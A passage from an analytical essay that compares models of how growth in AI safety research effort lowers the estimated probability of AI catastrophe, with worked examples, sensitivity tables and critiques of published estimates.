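The estimate's author responded with a different correction, in which each additional researcher contributes slightly less than the one before. The rate of decline depends on how much less the community would achieve at half its size. Suppose that 500 people would achieve 70% of what 1,000 do. The second 500 then contribute 30/70, or 0.43 times, as much as the first 500, and the thousandth researcher contributes 38% of the average. This version also caps the chance of averting the disaster at about 12%, however many people join.

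The doubling rule has no such ceiling. If R₀ is the risk at today's total effort E₀ and c is the cut per doubling, the risk at a later total E is

risk = R₀ × (1 − c)^d, where d = log₂(E / E₀)

If each doubling of research cuts the remaining risk by 10%, seven doublings, or 128 times as much research, reduce a 50% risk to 24%. With a 5% cut per doubling, the same research reduces it only to 35%.

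*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, April 2026) uses the same rule in a calculator for students choosing a career. The default cut is 5% per doubling, with 3% as a very sceptical setting. Hazem took the idea from the 2022 comment and found no measurement of the right value, so the two sources amount to a single guess. The result also depends heavily on the starting risk. The calculator used a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. Because the rule is proportional, this correction multiplies the benefit of every researcher by 33. Hazem accepted it and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

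Readers of both estimates questioned the form of the rule as well as the size of the cut in risk. One argued that the hundredth colleague could matter more than the second, because a brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone while a whole organisation might. Others questioned whether more safety research reduces risk at all. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's calculator, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. In reply, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. After two doublings, a 50% risk would fall to 42.5% under these assumptions, compared with 40.5% if the research certainly helps.

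A less obvious weakness affects high starting risks. For someone who starts at 99%, a 10% cut brings the risk down to 89%, which changes the odds of catastrophe from 99 to 1 to about 8 to 1. For someone who starts at 20%, the risk falls to 18% and the odds barely change. It's hard to see why the same research should be so much stronger evidence of safety for the pessimist than for the optimist. Anyone who starts above about 70% should probably assume instead that each doubling divides the odds by a fixed number.

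### Why steady growth gives a steady yearly fall

If the workforce has always grown at a constant rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate too. At 21% a year, effort goes through log₂(1.21) = 0.275 doublings every year. With a 10% cut per doubling, each year of delay multiplies the risk by

0.9^0.275 = 0.971

Risk therefore falls by 2.9% of its current value every year. For a seven-year delay, from 2028 to 2035, the results are:

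| Annual growth | Doublings of effort, 2028 to 2035 | Yearly fall in risk (10% cut) | Risk in 2035 ÷ risk in 2028 (10% cut) | The same with a 5% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.4 | 2.1% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 21% | 1.9 | 2.9% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 3.3% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 32% | 2.8 | 4.1% | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 64% | 5.0 | 7.2% | 0.59 | 0.77 |

At 21% growth, the delay multiplies total effort by 3.8 but removes less than a fifth of the risk. The result depends a little on how the modeller treats past work. The delay leaves 79% of the risk if the modeller uses the estimate of 1,900 researcher-years done by 2025 instead of the larger figure from the 21% curve, and 74% if the modeller counts only work since 2025.

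The doubling rule and McAleese's straight line give similar estimates for decades, although they look very different. Both columns below start at 50% in 2022, and the doubling rule uses 21% growth and a 10% cut.

| Arrival date | One point a year | 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 44% | 42% |
| 2035 | 37% | 34% |
| 2045 | 27% | 26% |
| 2072 | 0% | 12% |

This agreement is weak support for either rule, since both rest on guesses. But the choice between them matters little to a modeller who expects dangerous AI before 2045, except that only the doubling rule can include a growth rate.

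Some models assume a yearly fall in AI risk without modelling the number of researchers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* tries a fall of 10% a year, alongside a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity dies out for some other reason. Waiting another year is then worthwhile as long as 10% of the remaining AI risk is more than 0.1%, which means until the AI risk is down to about 1%. But if each doubling of total effort cuts the risk by 10%, the risk falls 10% a year only if effort doubles every year. If effort grows 21% a year, each doubling would have to cut the risk by 32% to produce the same yearly fall. With a 10% cut per doubling, that growth lowers the risk by only 2.9% a year, and waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk is down to about 3.4%.

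The decision also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026) takes the viewpoint of people alive now, who will die of something else if superintelligence never comes. He finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, even when his models include safety progress. He also finds that for many settings the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

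### An S-shaped curve

With an S-shaped curve, early research barely changes the chance of success, later research changes it a lot, and research after that adds little because the problem is nearly solved. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used such a curve to work out how fast donors should spend. This is the model whose budget relied on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Its probability that advanced AI goes well is

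Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where S is preparedness, S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. Preparedness combines two stocks, research and influence over AI developers, because good research is of little use if developers ignore it. The central inputs were a 10% chance of success if the AI had arrived in 2022 and a steepness of 0.15.

Cook and Corlouer meant that 10% to apply only to worlds where effort makes a difference, not to those where AI would go well or badly whatever anyone did. Excluding those other worlds doesn't change the best spending plan, but it does change the probability of catastrophe, so a modeller who borrows the curve has to add them back.

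The model's growth inputs are for money. Research spending starts in 2005 and grows by 25% a year up to 2022. After that, the donors' capital grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. Doubling the yearly research budget produces only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as much new research, and existing research loses about 3% of its value each year. Returns therefore diminish much more strongly than in a sum of researcher-years. When the budget grows by 25% a year, new research grows by only about 7% a year, since 1.25^0.3 = 1.07. If Cook and Corlouer are right about this, cumulative effort overstates progress even before the response function is applied. But they were very unsure of the exponent and gave it a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.6.

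An invented example shows how the S-curve converts researcher-years into a chance of success, with cumulative effort on the 21% curve in place of preparedness. The chance starts at 10% in 2025 and would reach 50% at 20,000 researcher-years.

| Arrival date | Total effort | Risk | Fall in risk from 1,000 extra researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5,600 | 87% | 1.5 points |
| 2035 | 21,200 | 46% | 3.2 points |
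| 2045 | 142,500 | almost 0% | almost none |

Under the doubling rule, with a 50% risk in 2025, the same extra work would remove about 1.2 percentage points in 2028 and 0.3 in 2035. The two rules therefore imply different levels of risk and different times when extra researchers are most useful. The S-curve also makes the risk far more sensitive to headcount near its middle. If the true total in 2035 were 10,600 researcher-years instead of 21,200, with the curve unchanged, the risk would be 77%.

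There is a good argument for this shape. Suppose researchers will solve alignment once their work passes some unknown threshold, and a modeller's uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Each unit of research then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, wherever the modeller thinks the threshold lies. A discovery that moved an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% would move a pessimist's from 99% to about 98%. Both would have roughly halved the odds of catastrophe, so they could agree on how much the discovery had helped. But the estimate depends more on where the field is now on the curve than on anything else in the formula, and nobody knows where that is.

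Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if donors get a warning that advanced AI is close and can spend money at the last minute. Spending 10% of their capital over six months raised the model's measure of success by 36% compared with no warning, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the prospect of a warning made it better to spend more beforehand.

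A critic then found an error that affects these results. In the model, the value of money spent after the warning, relative to money spent before it, depends on the unit of currency. The model raises ordinary research spending to the power 0.3 and last-minute research spending to the power 0.05. Switching from millions of dollars to dollars multiplies the first by 63 and the second by 2, so last-minute research appears 32 times less valuable relative to earlier work even though spending hasn't changed. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after a warning, so the error didn't affect them. That is fair, but the error still affects the 36% and 56%. The critic thought the model was roughly the right approach but its mistakes made the numerical conclusions unreliable.

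The authors thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research the donors don't fund. If there is a lot of that research, the donors' spending makes little difference. The equivalent problem for a model built on a headcount is researchers missing from the list.

### A fixed amount of work

An essay from early 2026 instead compares alignment with finished engineering projects, using rough estimates from AI chatbots of the work each took. By these estimates, making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the Apollo moon landings, including the rocketry that led up to them, took about 3.5 million. The estimates for AI safety so far ranged from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a midpoint of around 10,000. That midpoint is well above the 1,900 estimated from McAleese's counts, partly because the essay includes people who work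 on safety for only part of their time.

The author then estimated how much of the work on alignment had been done. At a similar stage, steam engineers had the safety valve and most of thermodynamics, while rocket engineers had missiles that flew 200 miles and crashed. Alignment seemed to lie between the two, with perhaps 10% of the work done, or 20% excluding the routine part. If 10,000 person-years are 10% of the work, all of it would take 100,000. If the workforce grew 20% a year, researchers would have finished 25% of the work after five years and all of it after about 12.6 years, in 2038. If growth rose immediately to 50% a year, they would have finished 40% after five years and all of it after about 7.5 years.

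These dates depend almost entirely on the 10%, which the author calls a gut feeling. The comparison with past projects may also mislead, because a person-year in 1850 isn't the same amount of work as one with modern computers. The author concedes that alignment may need a new theory that no amount of the current work would produce. The approach is still useful because it requires modellers to state how large the task might be.

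Turning the fixed total into a probability requires a range for that total and a rule for unfinished work. The harshest rule is that a partly solved problem gives no protection. Suppose the true total lies between 15,000 person-years, the low figure for steam, and 3.5 million, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. The range contains 7.9 doublings, so once effort passes 15,000, each further doubling adds about 13 percentage points to the chance that researchers have finished. On the 21% curve, the 21,200 researcher-years done by 2035 give a 6% chance, and the 8,200 done by 2030 give none. The rule is probably too harsh, since a method that works on most systems would surely lower the risk somewhat.

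### When missing researchers cancel out

Suppose that every published count has missed half the researchers. On the 21% curve, the total in 2025 is then 6,300 researcher-years instead of 3,150, and the total by 2035 is 42,400 instead of 21,200. The doubling rule uses only the ratio between them:

21,200 / 3,150 = 42,400 / 6,300 = 6.7

Effort still doubles 2.75 times and the risk still falls by a quarter. The missing researchers don't change this result because the modeller judged the starting risk from the state of the field, which already reflected their work.

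If the total is fixed at 100,000 researcher-years, the same error raises the projected share of the work done by 2035 from 21% to 42% and moves the finish from about 2043 to about 2039. With the total spread between steam and Apollo, the chance of finishing by 2035 rises from 6% to 19%. But if the modeller derives the total from a judgement that the field is 10% done, as the essay did, the error cancels again because doubling the count also doubles the total.

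The undercount cancels out only if the missing share of effort stays the same, and that share may change because papers from outside the safety organisations are growing rapidly in number. If the counts included half of all effort up to 2025 but only a quarter of all effort up to 2035, true effort would have doubled one more time than the counts show. With a 10% cut in risk per doubling, the final risk would be a further 10% lower.

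An undercount also never cancels out of an estimate of what one more researcher achieves. If each doubling of total effort cuts the risk by 10%, an extra researcher-year lowers the risk by about 0.152 × risk / total effort. So if the field has done twice as much work as counted, each newcomer achieves half as much as estimated. The headcount therefore matters more for choosing a career than for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

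### Which inputs matter most

A full calculation can use the central values from earlier: 600 researchers in 2025, 25% growth, arrival in 2030 and 1,900 researcher-years of past work. The cut in risk per doubling is 10%, and the assumed risk if dangerous AI had arrived in 2025 is 50%.

1. New effort is (600 / 0.223) × (1.25^5 − 1), or about 5,500 researcher-years.
2. The total rises from 1,900 to 7,400, which is 3.9 times as much.
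3. That is log₂(3.9), or 1.96, doublings.
4. The risk is 50% × 0.9^1.96, or about 41%.

The next table changes one input at a time. The cut per doubling ranges from Hazem's sceptical 3% to 20%, which is twice the highest value in the original comment. The starting risk ranges from 10% to 90%, which are McAleese's limits. The last column gives the results for a 2040 arrival, for which the central estimate is 29%.

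| Input | Range | Risk in 2030 | Spread in points | Spread for a 2040 arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 10% to 90% | 8% to 73% | 65 | 46 |
| Arrival date | 2027 to 2040 | 46% to 29% | 17 | – |
| Cut per doubling | 3% to 20% | 47% to 32% | 15 | 27 |
| Headcount, past work fixed | 400 to 1,000 | 42% to 38% | 4 | 4 |
| Growth rate | 15% to 35% | 42% to 40% | 2 | 7 |
| Headcount, all years wrong by the same factor | 400 to 1,000 | 41% | 0 | 0 |

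The starting risk affects the estimate by far the most, and it can't be derived from the number of researchers. The arrival date matters next most, followed by the reduction in risk per doubling of effort, but that order reverses if AI arrives late. Headcount and growth matter least for a 2030 arrival, although they have the most data behind them. For later arrival dates, growth matters more than headcount, as it also does in estimates of cumulative effort.

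This ranking depends on the doubling rule, which uses logarithms and so shrinks every error in effort. Under the S-curve or a fixed total, a headcount that is too low by half can shift the estimated probability by more than ten percentage points, as the earlier examples show. AI labour could also matter more than any plausible error in the headcount, though even a total of 17,900 researcher-years by 2030 instead of 8,200 would lower the risk by only a further 11% in relative terms.

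The final step is to average the risk over the possible arrival dates, weighting each date by its probability. If the risk is 46% for arrival in 2027, 41% for 2030 and 29% for 2040, and those dates have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the average risk is 39%, slightly below the 41% at the median date.

The expected arrival date of AI affects spending decisions as well as the estimate of catastrophe. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the S-shaped model to estimate how much donors gain by correcting a mistaken belief about that date. Donors who had been nearly certain of a middling date and learned that AI was coming soon could improve the model's measure of success by 40% by changing their spending plan, while those who made the opposite correction gained 20%. Expecting AI too late was therefore the worse mistake in the model,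 although the figures depend on the original model's doubtful inputs.

### Few researchers now or more resources later

Forethought counts the compounding of resources as a reason to plan around later arrival dates. But a common argument for planning around early dates is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought accepts both points, and also expects governments and other donors to have done more by a later date, which leaves fewer good opportunities and less risk to remove.

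Under the doubling rule, with effort growing 21% a year and each doubling cutting the risk by 10%, total effort is 4.6 times larger by 2035 than in 2027, and the risk is 0.79 times as high. One extra researcher-year therefore lowers the risk 5.8 times as much if the danger comes in 2027 as it does if the danger comes in 2035. If the person's contribution compounds as fast as the field grows, perhaps because they invest money or train others who train others, it will be 4.6 times larger by 2035, and the ratio falls from 5.8 to 1.26.

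Forethought adds one more factor, the value of the future if AI doesn't take over. Its two authors estimate that this value is 29% or 54% higher with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a handful of people in control. That is enough to outweigh an advantage of 1.26 for early dates, but far too little to outweigh one of 5.8. This fits Forethought's advice that experienced people who can do the research now should focus on early dates and that donors should plan for dates closer to 2035. The value estimates are fragile, and the authors say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. A large error in these estimates might change the advice to donors but would not change the advice to experienced researchers.

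### When more researchers make no difference

All four response functions assume that extra effort helps. It won't if companies would solve alignment anyway or if no available method can work. A modeller can allow for both cases by applying the response function to only part of the risk. Suppose 20 points of a 50% starting risk come from worlds where research can't help. If effort grows 21% a year and each doubling cuts the other 30 points by 10%, the total risk is 47.5% for arrival in 2028 and 42.5% for 2035. The seven-year delay then multiplies the total risk by 0.89, compared with 0.82 when the response function applies to all of it.

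Adding researchers can also fail to help when the work can't be divided among them. An invented example from the debate supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Teams can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year projects. The other 100 go to four lines of theory that each take one person 25 years, because every idea depends on the one before. A field of 184 people could finish everything in 25 years, and a million people couldn't do it any faster. If dangerous AI arrived in ten years, the theory would be unfinished however many people were hired.

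The person who proposed this example thinks that building a theory of how minds pursue goals is slow work, while large teams can share the work of studying an existing AI system's behaviour. A related complaint is that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research programmes instead of speeding up someone else's, so four times as many people don't finish in a quarter of the time. Others reply that a young field needs new directions. If a few ideas turn out to be far better than the rest, more attempts give a better chance of finding one. In one reader's simulation, the expected quality of the best idea rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But it may still take several years to tell whether each attempt works.

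Cook and Corlouer's model has a setting for part of this, which makes new research easier or harder as old research accumulates. They left it at zero, with a 90% range from −1.5 to 1, because they couldn't tell which effect was stronger. A modeller who thinks theory is the obstacle should set a minimum number of years before the risk can fall, however large the workforce.
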